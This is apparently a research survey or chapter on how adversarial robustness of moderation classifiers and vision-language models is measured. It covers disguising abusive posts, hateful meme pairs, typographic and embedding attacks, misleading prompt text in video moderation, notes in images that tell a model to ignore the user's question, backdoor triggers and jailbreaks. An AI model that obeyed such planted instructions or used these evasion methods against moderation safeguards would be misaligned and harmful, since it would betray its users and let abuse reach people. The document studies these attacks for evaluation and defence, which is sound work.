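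Suppose an attack alters 1,000 abusive posts and gets 800 past a classifier, for a reported success rate of 80%. People then read 200 of those 800 and find the abuse intact in 140, or 70%. This suggests that about 560 of the 800 are still abusive, which lowers the success rate to 56%. Because people read only 200 posts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 61%.

The table applies the shares from three studies to the same 80%. The studies used different tasks and attacks, so the last column illustrates how much the check can matter but doesn't estimate any one attack's success rate.

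| Study | An altered text is valid if | Valid share | 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, before filtering | People judge it toxic | 88.5% | 71% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | A reader gives it the original label | 71.9% | 57% |
| Wang and colleagues | At least four of five annotators give it the original label | About 10% | 8% |

In the example, it would be misleading to discard the 240 invalid posts and report 560 out of 760, or 74%, because the attacker tried to disguise those 240 posts and failed. The 74% measures only how often a classifier misses text that really is abusive. Kang and colleagues also count only valid texts, and the seven detectors they tested missed 69.5% of the disguised toxic texts on average. Before the disguises, 77.5% of the model's replies were toxic and the detectors missed 68.4% of those, so about 53% of attempts produced a toxic reply that went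 undetected.

The 56% may also understate what the attacker could do. The attack stopped at the first version of each post that passed its faulty check. With a better check, it would have kept searching and might have found valid versions of some of the 240 posts.

Invalid examples distort the results most for the best classifiers. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails missed 8.9% of the altered comments in one part of the filtered TaeBench collection, and Meta's Llama Guard missed 77.2%. Annotators judged about 5.8% of the filtered texts to be non-toxic. If that share holds for this part and NeMo Guardrails correctly passed all the non-toxic texts, it missed 3.3% of the toxic ones. The same correction would lower Llama Guard's figure only to 75.8%.

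### When people disagreed before the attack

These corrections assume that each original post had a correct label. Toxicity labels are often disputed, because people differ over what counts as an insult and how much can be excused as a joke. Researchers avoid this problem in several ways. Fazlija and colleagues' definition covers only pictures with exactly one correct label, and takes the most common human answer as that label. Wang and colleagues required four of five annotators to agree. Zhu and colleagues told annotators to apply a fixed definition of toxicity even where their own was broader or narrower, so an ordinary request for sex advice counted as toxic.

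All of this makes robustness easier to measure, but excluding disputed posts leaves out many of the posts that are hardest for a moderation system. When annotators are given a fixed definition, their agreement shows only that they can apply it, which is enough if the definition is the platform's own policy.

Using the majority label to decide whether an edit kept the meaning can also mislead. Suppose 52% of readers call a post toxic before an edit and 48% do afterward. The edit counts as invalid because the majority label changed, although the share fell by only four percentage points. If the share instead falls from 95% to 55%, the edit counts as valid because the label is the same, although far fewer readers now call the post toxic.

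An alternative is to compare the shares themselves. Let p(x) be the share of readers who call the original toxic and p(x') the share for the altered version. The edit preserves the toxicity, as far as readers are concerned, if

|p(x') − p(x)| ≤ t

for some small tolerance t, such as 5 percentage points. A robust classifier's toxicity score should then also change little. If the share of readers falls from 60% to 57% while the classifier's score falls from 0.62 to 0.08, the attack has worked. This is true even though nobody can say whether removing the original post would have been correct.

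The drawback is that estimating the share for one post to within ten points takes about 100 readers. With only five, one vote changes the estimate by 20 points. Researchers can more easily measure the average change over many posts. Five readers for each of 1,000 posts would be enough to detect an average shift of a few points, though not to identify which posts lost their meaning.

Readers may also disagree because they know different things. A coded insult can be obvious to the group it targets but meaningless to most other people. If 90% of that group recognise it but only 10% of general readers do, a majority vote among general readers would wrongly classify the text as no longer abusive. A test of harassment should therefore include judges from the targeted group and report their answers separately.

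## What counts as the same content when image and text are combined?

Like the captioned pigsty described earlier, a meme can have a meaning that neither its picture nor its words have alone. "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment over a photograph of roses and an insult over one of a skunk, though few people would object to the words or the skunk separately. This is a problem for any definition that requires an alteration to preserve the content, because a change that looks harmless in one part can reverse the message of the whole, and checking each part separately will not reveal it.

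### Memes that come in pairs

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) use the skunk example in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, which introduced the Hateful Memes dataset of 10,000 memes. They wanted a test that a classifier couldn't pass by using only the words or only the picture. For each hateful meme, annotators therefore looked for benign confounders. A benign confounder is a minimal replacement of the picture or the words that makes the meme harmless. Another of their examples works like this:

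| Picture | Words | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbleweed | "Look how many people love you" | Nobody loves you |
| People | "Look how many people love you" | Many people love you |
| Tumbleweed | "Look how many people hate you" | Nobody hates you |

Changing "love" to "hate" replaces three letters and leaves the picture unchanged, but it turns a taunt into reassurance. As with "safe" and "unsafe", a classifier that is robust to every three-letter change must give both versions the same label.

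Large changes, however, can keep the meaning. Kiela and colleagues started from memes on public social media groups but did not want to republish pictures by unknown creators. Annotators put the words over a licensed stock photograph instead, and discarded the meme if they found no photograph that preserved its meaning and intent. The researchers later swapped pictures to reverse the meaning. Both kinds of swap can change nearly every pixel, so a limit on pixel distance can't separate those that keep the meaning from those that reverse it.

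In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the words and picture are combined, and 10% have words or a picture that is hateful alone. Another 20% are harmless because annotators replaced the picture, 20% because they replaced the words, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes. If each meme with a replaced picture shares its words with one hateful meme in the test set, a classifier that uses only the words will give both memes the same answer. It will get one of each pair wrong, so it can't score above 80%. BERT, using only the words, scored 62.8%. The best model that used both words and pictures scored 69.5%, and people scored 84.7%.

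The human score shows that some memes are debatable. The annotators agreed only moderately on how to label them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The pairs also have weaknesses. According to *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020), annotators had made most of the hateful memes harmless by replacing the words with a description of the picture. A classifier might learn that plain descriptions are harmless, without combining words and picture. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that the organisers of a later competition added harmless memes that one model, VisualBERT, had misclassified. These additions make the test harder, but they may make VisualBERT look worse than a rival that makes different mistakes.

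A stricter test than scoring each meme separately would treat a hateful meme and its harmless variants as one item, which is correct only if the classifier gets every version right. A classifier that ignored the picture would then fail every item with a replaced picture, and so would one that flagged everything. The test could also include memes with different pictures but the same message, for which the right answer stays the same.

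### Changing one part and holding the other fixed

Early attacks on meme classifiers treated the picture and the words as separate targets. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) attacked six classifiers trained on Hateful Memes. Some attacks kept the words fixed and changed each pixel by at most ε. Others kept the picture fixed and edited the words, mostly within a maximum edit distance, by adding emoji, misspelling or splitting words, or using decorative letters. They also combined image and text attacks.

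The study focuses mainly on attackers with partial knowledge, who don't have the classifier but may have its training data or a public object detector that it uses to process pictures. The table gives the share of memes that a classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

| What the attacker has | Only the picture changed | Only the words changed |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 100% for some, 18–30% for others | 25–30% |
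| Its training data | 44% | 16–19% |
| Its public object detector | 45% | Not tested |
| Unrelated public image models | 12–17% | Not tested |
| Nothing (random changes) | 5–8% | 9–15% |

When an attacker with only the training data changed both the image and the text, the most vulnerable classifier mislabelled 73% of the memes it had previously labelled correctly. It had labelled only 58.8% of the unaltered memes correctly, on a task where guessing scores 50%, so the attack created new errors on about 43% of all memes.

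The attack that used the object detector relied on the dataset's pairs. To disguise the skunk meme, it would slightly alter the skunk photograph until the detector's internal values for it nearly matched those for the roses. People would still see a skunk and understand the insult, but the classifier would in effect receive the harmless version.

Against classifiers that use the detector, attackers with full access succeeded only 18–30% of the time, compared with 45% for attackers with access to just the detector. Attackers with full access could have run the detector-only attack too, so their lower success rate reflects a poorly designed attack rather than a robust classifier. Evtimov and colleagues say that stronger full-access attacks probably exist.

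They required the altered memes to keep their meaning and relied on the limits to ensure this, but changing one letter is enough to turn "smell" into "small" and lose the insult.

In *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions*, Verma, Vinay and colleagues (2022) kept a post's picture and original text and added more text. They extracted keywords from the text and the names of prominent objects in the picture, then trained a language model to write a relevant sentence around those words that would also make the classifier fail. One tweet about a California wildfire described communities "reduced to ash". After the model added a clumsy question about the same devastation, the classifier's label changed from infrastructure damage to "not humanitarian".

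On disaster tweets, the added text lowered the classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.734 to 0.564. On Reddit posts sorted by emotion, the score fell from 0.793 to 0.614. Adding a random web address to the disaster tweets lowered the score only to 0.705, so the amount of extra text probably doesn't fully explain the larger drop.

Keeping all the original content does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same. One tweet, about children in Puerto Rico who couldn't go to school, belonged to the category "affected individuals". When a sentence was added about a man looking at "a damaged roof and building", the classifier switched to infrastructure damage, which is arguably a reasonable label for the longer tweet. Verma and colleagues asked people whether the posts looked real (altered posts scored 3.38 out of 5, and originals 3.61), but not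 whether the original category still fitted best. They also warn that their method doesn't suit hateful memes, where the connection between picture and words is less direct.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the classifiers date from 2020 and 2022. In *Watch, Listen, Understand, Mislead*, Mustakim, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested newer general-purpose models on short videos. They describe their attack as one on a model's processing of video, sound and overall meaning, but they added only text to the prompt and left the videos and soundtracks unaltered.

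Four people labelled 1,009 YouTube videos, each about 10 to 90 seconds long, as appropriate or inappropriate, with very high agreement. Each model received five still frames from a video, a transcript and a description of the sound. It also received about 2,000 characters of misleading descriptions of the video, the sound and the overall meaning, which presented harmful videos as light-hearted and harmless ones as disturbing. The model wrote an explanation of the video, then labelled the video from that explanation alone. The table shows how often five of the ten models gave the wrong label.

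| Model | Misleading video description | Misleading sound description | Misleading overall description | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81.1% | 84.0% | 80.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.0% | 85.1% | 79.3% | 89.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 66.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% | 77.0% |
| LLaVA 13B | 46.0% | 21.3% | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.6% | 85.3% | 98.4% | 95.3% |

Under the combined attack, the ten models mislabeled 77% to 95% of the videos. These figures include any errors the models would have made without the attack. But a model that guessed would be wrong only about half the time, so the misleading text must account for much of the effect.

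Descriptions that denied what was in the video often failed because the models detected the mismatch. Descriptions that kept the facts but reinterpreted them, for example by presenting laughter as mockery, worked better. The two-step procedure may also have helped the attack, because the model no longer had the frames when it assigned the label.

Who could carry out this attack depends on how a platform writes its prompts. An uploader can write a misleading description of their own video, and someone who files a false report can do the same for another person's video. Neither can normally write the rest of the prompt, which in this study warned the model that online content can mislead and told it to be firm.

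Whether viewers read the added text also matters. Text that only the model receives doesn't change the video's correct label, but text shown below the video becomes part of the post and may change what the post means.

### Reading the label instead of the object

Words can also appear inside the picture. OpenAI trained CLIP, a widely used model, to convert pictures and texts into embeddings in one shared space, with each picture close to its caption. To classify a photograph of a clock, one compares its embedding with those of "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi" and picks the closer. If someone puts a note with the word "taxi" beside the clock, the photograph's embedding often moves towards that of "a photo of a taxi". Researchers call this a typographic attack.

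Many larger vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder and may inherit this weakness. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces the weakness to parts of the encoder that mainly represent written words and reduces it by adjusting those parts.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how written words in an image affect a model's accuracy at identifying objects. It used 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points.

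| Model | Word covered up | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models use the same image encoder as the CLIP model in the first row, so a larger language model seems to compensate for much of the encoder's weakness.

Westerhoff and colleagues always treat the object as the correct answer. This suits their question, which asks what the picture depicts, but it is a poor general rule. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies the use of stickers with misleading words to attack household robots. A robot that ignored all writing would resist these stickers, but it would also ignore the word "bleach" on a bottle of clear liquid.

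The same picture can therefore have two correct answers. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) uses photographs of one kind of object with the name of another written on them. The model has to read the word in one test and ignore it in another. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, object that most tests and defences concentrate on recognising objects and so encourage models to ignore text. A driving system has to recognise pedestrians and also read traffic signs. The reference judgement needs the user's question q as well as the picture, so the template's o(x') becomes o(x', q).

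In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) show that the effect of misleading text in a picture depends on the question the model is asked. They first altered the misleading text in 600 pictures and tested two models. Blurring the text, rotating it or changing its font raised average accuracy only from 57% to 65%. Removing it or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 87%, close to the 89% for pictures without misleading text. They then replaced the text with other words, some relevant to the question and some not. If the question was about the colour of a cloth, for example, the name of a colour could still mislead the models. Words unrelated to the question had little effect, whether or not they matched something in the picture.

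Their results also suggest that the sticky-note test has become too easy. GPT-4.1 mini scored 99% on it, but only 54.8% when the pictures contained misleading text that a vision-language model had written to suit each one.

Lu and colleagues use these findings to build a defence. It makes two copies of the picture and replaces text that might affect the answer with an irrelevant word, using a different word in each copy. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, the system uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer for the original picture. Across all the attacks, the defence raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 72.7% to 85.8%.

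With the defence, one model kept only about 80% of its usual performance on ordinary questions that require reading. Deleting the text was worse than the defence by 37 to 42 percentage points across three models. A test that uses only misleading labels would miss these losses and could rank deletion first.

### A small change aimed at a chosen meaning

A shared embedding space also allows attacks without any visible word. The attacker chooses a text y, such as "a photo of a volcano", and makes small changes to a picture x until its embedding is close to that of y. Any program that uses the embedding may then treat x as a picture of a volcano. Evtimov and colleagues had used a similar idea with a harmless picture as the target, but here the attacker needs only a written phrase.

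*GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) combines a norm limit on changes to the picture with a goal that depends on the meaning of the output. The attacker can change each colour value of an image x by at most 32/255, and aims to make other programs produce output about a target y while people still see the content of x.

Closeness to the target text turns out not to be enough. Although CLIP's developers trained matching pictures and texts to be close, pictures and texts still occupy separate regions of the space, with what researchers call a modality gap between them. Let e(x) be the embedding of x, scaled to length 1, and let g be the direction from the average picture embedding to the average text embedding. The attack looks for the change δ that maximises

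e(x + δ) · e(y) + λ (e(y) − e(x + δ)) · g, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 32/255.

The first term is the similarity between the altered picture and the target text. The second term is larger when the altered picture stays on the picture side of the gap, and λ sets this term's weight.

Suppose the target text is at 0.5 along the direction g, and λ is 0.5. One altered picture has a similarity of 0.60 to the text but has moved to 0.4, near the texts. Another has a similarity of 0.55 but has stayed at 0.1, among the pictures. The first scores 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.65 and the second 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.75, so the attack selects the second.

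On CLIP, the attack made a classifier choose the target every time, with or without the second term. On a program that writes captions, the second term raised the attack's success rate from 44.0% to 57.4%. The attack counted as successful there if the target was among the ten best matches for the caption out of 1,000 categories, which happened for only 2% of unaltered pictures.

Staying on the picture side also worked better against a captioner trained on text embeddings, so the first captioner's training on picture embeddings can't be the whole explanation. The term had mixed effects when ImageBind, another model with a shared space, was used to find a matching picture in a collection. It raised the success rate at three of the nine similarity levels tested and lowered it at five.

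An encoder's robustness depends on the program that uses it. The same method fooled the classifier every time but the captioner only about half the time, and other programs may respond differently.

It is also unclear how well limiting the norm preserves what people see, since 32/255 is four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. Sawai and Zhou aim only for people to still perceive the original content, so the change can be visible. Most photographs would probably meet that goal at 32/255, but Sawai and Zhou report no check with human viewers.

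### Misreading a picture or obeying it

A note with the word "taxi" can make a model misidentify a clock. Similarly, the altered drug photograph described earlier works because the model mistakes one product for another. A note with instructions to ignore the user's question and recommend a particular shop causes a different kind of failure. The model may identify every object and transcribe every word in the picture correctly, but it treats the note's words as the user's instructions.

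Asking the model to describe the picture can help distinguish misperception from obedience. If it describes the clock as a taxi, it has misperceived the picture. If it reports the note accurately but later recommends the shop, it has obeyed the note. The check is imperfect because the note may also affect the description.

Making a model better at reading text in images may not prevent the second failure, since a model has to read an instruction before it can follow it. Following such an instruction is also sometimes correct. If a user photographs a form and asks for help completing it as instructed, the model should do what the form requires. The correct response depends on whose instructions the model is supposed to follow, which can't be determined from the picture.

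This distinction is part of a broader classification in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (March 2026). They sort attacks by the attacker's main goal rather than by whether the attacker alters pictures, sound or text.

| What the attacker wants | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unreliable answers | A false description of a picture | 20 |
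| Forbidden content | Harmful advice that the model should refuse to give | 21 |
| Control of the model's actions | Using a calendar tool without the user's request | 14 |
| Hidden behaviour from training | An attacker-chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears | 11 |

The survey counts 65 studies, one of which belongs to two groups. Sorting by goal keeps related attacks together, because the same technique can serve several purposes. Small changes to a picture can make a model describe it falsely, and in one study they made a model use tools the user hadn't asked it to use. A picture can therefore carry an instruction without containing readable words.

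The survey's general formula for an attack is less flexible. It sets a separate limit for each kind of input, ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ, where δᵢ is the change to the picture, the sound or the text. Jain and colleagues call this the typical constraint, but a visible note in a picture doesn't have to satisfy it. Separate limits also can't guarantee that the combination keeps its meaning, as the tumbleweed meme shows. Researchers can still use such limits to describe what an attacker can change, provided people judge the altered picture and words together.

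## Does robustness to small changes carry over to realistic attacks?

A misspelled insult, a rewritten program and a visible note in a picture all fall outside the small changes that most researchers use in training and testing. If robustness to small changes also makes models robust to attacks like these, the standard definition is a useful proxy even where it is unrealistic. Otherwise, the case for replacing it is stronger.

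Training a model on small changes might make it harder to fool in other ways. A high score for robustness to small changes might also indicate that a model is hard to fool in general, though either claim could be true without the other.

### Training on attacks

Most of the evidence comes from adversarial training, which fits a model to the worst allowed version of each training example. If θ stands for the model's parameters and L for its loss, it looks for

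min over θ of the average of [ max over x' in A(x) of L(θ, x', y) ],

where y is the correct label of x. An attack has to search A(x) again each time the developers adjust θ.

The repeated searches add a lot of computation to training. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of eight to ten times the computing power of ordinary training. Developers can reduce this by training normally first and using altered examples only in the last few rounds. They can also attack the finished model once, add the altered examples to the training data and retrain.

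The formula works for any allowed set if the search is fast enough. In the study's malware tests, projected gradient descent took 0.002 seconds to alter one list of features. AIMED, an attack that modifies real Windows programs and runs them to check that they still work, took 45 seconds per program. At those speeds, 1,500 examples take 3 seconds with projected gradient descent and about 19 hours with AIMED. Developers would save a lot of time if the quickly made examples also protected a model from the realistic attack.

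### Text, network traffic and malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this in three domains. For text, they trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews, offensive tweets and news. The attack that needs little compute was DeepWordBug, which replaces letters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. The table shows accuracy under PWWS, which is the fairest comparison because none of the models had trained on it.

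| Texts | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler's synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings produced 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on synonyms did. Against TextFooler itself, it produced only 12% to 31%. Training on four times as many misspelled examples didn't close the gap.

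The researchers call misspellings unrealistic because they break grammar rules and a proofreading tool can easily catch them. But for someone who sends abuse, misspellings could be the realistic attack and TextFooler the unrealistic one. Chen and colleagues' simple attack, which they modelled partly on real messages, edits spelling, whereas TextFooler often changes what a text means. The experiment also didn't test whether training on synonyms protects a classifier from misspellings.

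A misspelling is not a small change as measured by a norm, so results on misspellings are indirect evidence about the standard definition. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained networks to be stable inside a small ball around each word's embedding, and the networks did no better than guessing on negation.

The second domain was botnets, networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. The detectors receive network traffic statistics that must agree with each other. For instance, the number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Projected gradient descent does not enforce such rules, and every record it produced broke them. The realistic attack, FENCE, keeps related numbers consistent.

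Training on the impossible records worked as well against FENCE as training on records altered by FENCE. The undefended detectors for three botnets correctly classified 0%, 71% and 85% of the FENCE-altered records. After either kind of training, all three correctly classified 100%, and training on the impossible records reduced performance on ordinary traffic less.

This success may have come with more false alarms. FENCE only disguised botnet traffic as normal traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%. For traffic that FENCE had not altered, the study reports the ROC AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random botnet record a higher score than a random normal one. This figure would not change if the detector ranked records in the same order but flagged more of them. Without the false alarm rate, readers cannot tell how much of the protection came from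 better detection.

For malware, retraining on examples that were easier to produce didn't help the detector recognise realistic attacks. The undefended detector recognised 76.3% of the programs that AIMED had altered. Retraining on 1,500 of AIMED's own examples raised this to 95.2%, but retraining on examples from three easier attacks, which altered feature lists, left it between 75.4% and 76.8%. Using 6,000 of the easier examples didn't help either. One of the three attacks, MoEvA2, produced only lists that obeyed the researchers' rules for valid files, so obeying such rules isn't enough to make examples useful for retraining.

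Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by where each attack moves an input. They compare directions using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, and distances using

aggressiveness = (distance from x to x') / (distance from x to the nearest real example of the target class),

where the target class is the answer the attacker wants. An attack with an aggressiveness of 1 moves an input as far as the nearest genuine example of that class.

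| Domain | Similarity of direction | Aggressiveness of cheap attacks | Aggressiveness of realistic attack | Protection from cheap examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.89–0.92 | 0.78–0.90 | 0.80–0.84 | Partial |
| Botnets | 0.88–0.97 | 0.06–0.13 | 0.09–0.54 | Complete |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.01–0.02 | 42.26 | None |

The malware result fits this explanation, since AIMED moved programs thousands of times as far as the low-compute attacks did, and in a different direction. But distance and direction don't explain why botnet detectors gained more robustness than text classifiers. The directions were about equally similar in both domains, and the distances matched more closely for text.

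The study gives other reasons for that difference. Both botnet attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent through port 443. In the text experiments, examples made with synonyms were spread over a wider region than those made with misspellings. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers found them after seeing the results, and three domains are too few to test them.

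The training methods differed as well. The botnet detectors were neural networks that faced new attacks throughout their training. The malware detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, which the researchers retrained only once. They had designed some of the examples that took little computation to generate to fool a separate neural network, not the random forest. These differences may partly explain the contrast between the two domains.

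### Kinds of image attack left out of training

With images, researchers can train a model on one kind of change and test it on several others. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi trained classifiers on changes that were small according to LPIPS, the learned similarity measure, instead of a norm. They then tested the classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks, setting the strength of each so that people would find the changes about equally noticeable. The table gives the accuracy of four models.

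| Trained on | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG data | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ changes | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 changes | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| LPIPS changes | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

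In the last column, an image counts only if the model withstands every attack on it. The robustness gained from training on ℓ2 changes carried over well to each of the other attacks, but an attacker who could choose among the five attacks still succeeded on most images. Robustness from ℓ∞ training, the most common kind, carried over much less.

The researchers attribute the advantage of LPIPS to the similar sizes it gives to different kinds of change that people find equally noticeable, such as a warp and a colour shift. Norms give these changes very different sizes, so a norm ball containing both would have to be huge, and training on it would ruin the model's accuracy. With LPIPS, a moderate limit covers both.

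The LPIPS-trained model was still vulnerable to the kind of attack it was trained on. A stronger search for changes that were small by LPIPS cut its accuracy to 2.4%. The 32.5% is therefore its accuracy against five particular attacks only.

Those five attacks were all fairly subtle. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, later revised to include newer models) used more obvious ones. Its eight main attacks add things like snow, wood grain or coloured polygons, and an optimiser adjusts details such as the intensity of each snowflake to fool the model. A check with human viewers supported the assumption that the pictures kept their content. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for six models.

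| Model | Training | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Average of eight attacks | JPEG data | Polygons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Ordinary | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 16.1% |
| DINOv2 | Ordinary | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 46.2% |

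Training on small changes raised the average accuracy of ResNet-50, an older network, from 1.6% to 10.0% or 13.9%. The gain depended heavily on the attack. ℓ2 training raised accuracy from zero to 39.7% against changes to the JPEG data, but only to 0.3% against polygons.

The small-change score was a poor way to compare different networks. ConvNeXt-V2-large scored zero on it, yet did better against the eight attacks than both adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. DINOv2, which was trained on a very large image collection without adversarial training, had the highest average. However, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the two kinds of robustness were correlated across all their models, so the score is still somewhat informative.

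They also retested LPIPS training on 100 ImageNet classes. Its average accuracy against the eight attacks was 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-based training. The advantage was modest, and two of the eight attacks, JPEG and a form of warping, were of kinds that the designers of LPIPS training had already tested. Combining methods helped more. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix, which mixes complex patterns into the training pictures, raised the average for ℓ∞ training at 4/255 from 37.3% to 45.1%.

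### Robust image encoders in multimodal models

Earlier defences for models that answer questions about pictures retrained CLIP's image encoder to resist attacks but kept its embeddings close to the originals, so that it would still work with an existing language model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, dropped that restriction. They took a public encoder adversarially trained on a huge collection of captioned web pictures, and trained LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023, to use it. In a second version, they also attacked the pictures while training LLaVA-1.5, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255.

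The table shows results under the strongest attack at 8/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

| Image encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Answers, no attack | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE, an earlier defence | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Web-trained encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
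| Web-trained encoder, attacks in last stage | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The new encoder scored about 28 points higher than FARE on captions and 12 percentage points higher on answers. Attacking the pictures in the last stage helped only with a robust encoder. With ordinary CLIP, it cut the caption score on unaltered pictures to 54.8 and left the model with no robustness to the strongest attack.

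These are large gains against the kind of change used in training. Malik and colleagues also tried other attack algorithms and a jailbreak test, but these still changed pixels within a norm. The jailbreak test paired altered pictures with about 1,200 prompts meant to elicit toxic text. It used limits of up to 128/255 on each pixel change, which is half the brightness range and plainly visible. At that limit, the model with ordinary CLIP gave 541 toxic replies, the one with FARE gave 626, and the most robust version gave 261. The protection therefore extended to a different goal and to much larger pixel changes.

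Their only test without a norm limit did not involve an attacker. They applied 15 kinds of image corruption, such as fog and blur, at five strengths, and measured how far the caption score fell between the weakest and the strongest. The web-trained encoder's score fell further than ordinary CLIP's for ten of the 15, though one of those was nearly a tie. With fog, its score fell by 61%, compared with 14% for CLIP. With reduced contrast, it fell by 95%, compared with 31% for CLIP. Its score fell less than CLIP's under JPEG compression and warping.

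The comparison with ordinary CLIP matters more here than the one Malik and colleagues emphasise, in which their encoders mostly did better than earlier robust ones. Anyone can reduce a picture's contrast in a photo editor, and the model that best resists tiny changes may be easier to fool that way than ordinary CLIP. An experiment with an actual attacker would have to confirm this.

### A test for moderation classifiers

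Robustness carried over fully in the botnet experiment, partly for images and text, and not at all for malware. The difference seems to depend mainly on how closely the changes used in training resemble the attack. This suggests that robustness may carry over poorly in moderation, where an attacker may invert a picture's colours or hide an insult in a hotel review. None of the four studies trained a moderation classifier on norm-bounded changes and then tested it on disguises people really use.

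To settle the question, researchers could make four versions of one moderation classifier, each with the same number of extra training examples:

- ordinary posts
- posts with small changes to pixels or word embeddings
- posts with cheap visible edits, such as misspellings and inverted colours
- real disguises from a platform's records

They should set each version's threshold so that all four wrongly remove the same share of harmless posts, perhaps 1%. Otherwise a version could look robust just by removing more posts. People with experience of evading filters would then try to get banned content past a randomly chosen version. They would earn money for each post that gets through and that its intended readers understand. Existing collections such as TaeBench could add more test posts, but their disguises were generated by software.

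Suppose 60% of attempts succeed against the version trained on ordinary posts, 54% against the one trained on small changes and 30% against the one trained on real disguises. Training on small changes would then give only a fifth of the improvement that training on real disguises gives, and the platform should collect real disguises instead. If the 54% were 35%, training on small changes would work nearly as well. With 1,000 independent attempts per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about four percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish these outcomes.

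This would show whether the training helps, but not whether the standard small-change score is a good guide to which classifier to buy. To test the score, researchers would need to have the same people attack a dozen or more unrelated classifiers, then check whether those with the best scores were also the hardest to evade.

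## Measuring robustness when any input is allowed

Measuring robustness to small changes requires a starting input to change. There is no such input when testing whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb, because an attacker can type anything and the instructions are equally harmful whatever prompted them. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something its safeguards should prevent.

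Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain why the standard definition doesn't fit when any input is allowed. Whether an image classifier's answer is wrong depends on the picture, so researchers limited the norm of the attacker's change to prevent the attacker from simply swapping a picture of a cat for one of guacamole. But a chatbot should never give instructions for building a bomb, whatever the input. Because that output is wrong for every input, there is no natural place to set a limit on how much the attacker can change.

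If H is the set of outputs that the model must never produce, an attack succeeds if

f(x) is in H,

where x can be any text. The unrestricted-examples contest also let attackers submit anything, but its judges only had to tell a bird from a bicycle. Here, someone has to decide whether a page of free-form text is harmful, and people disagree about that.

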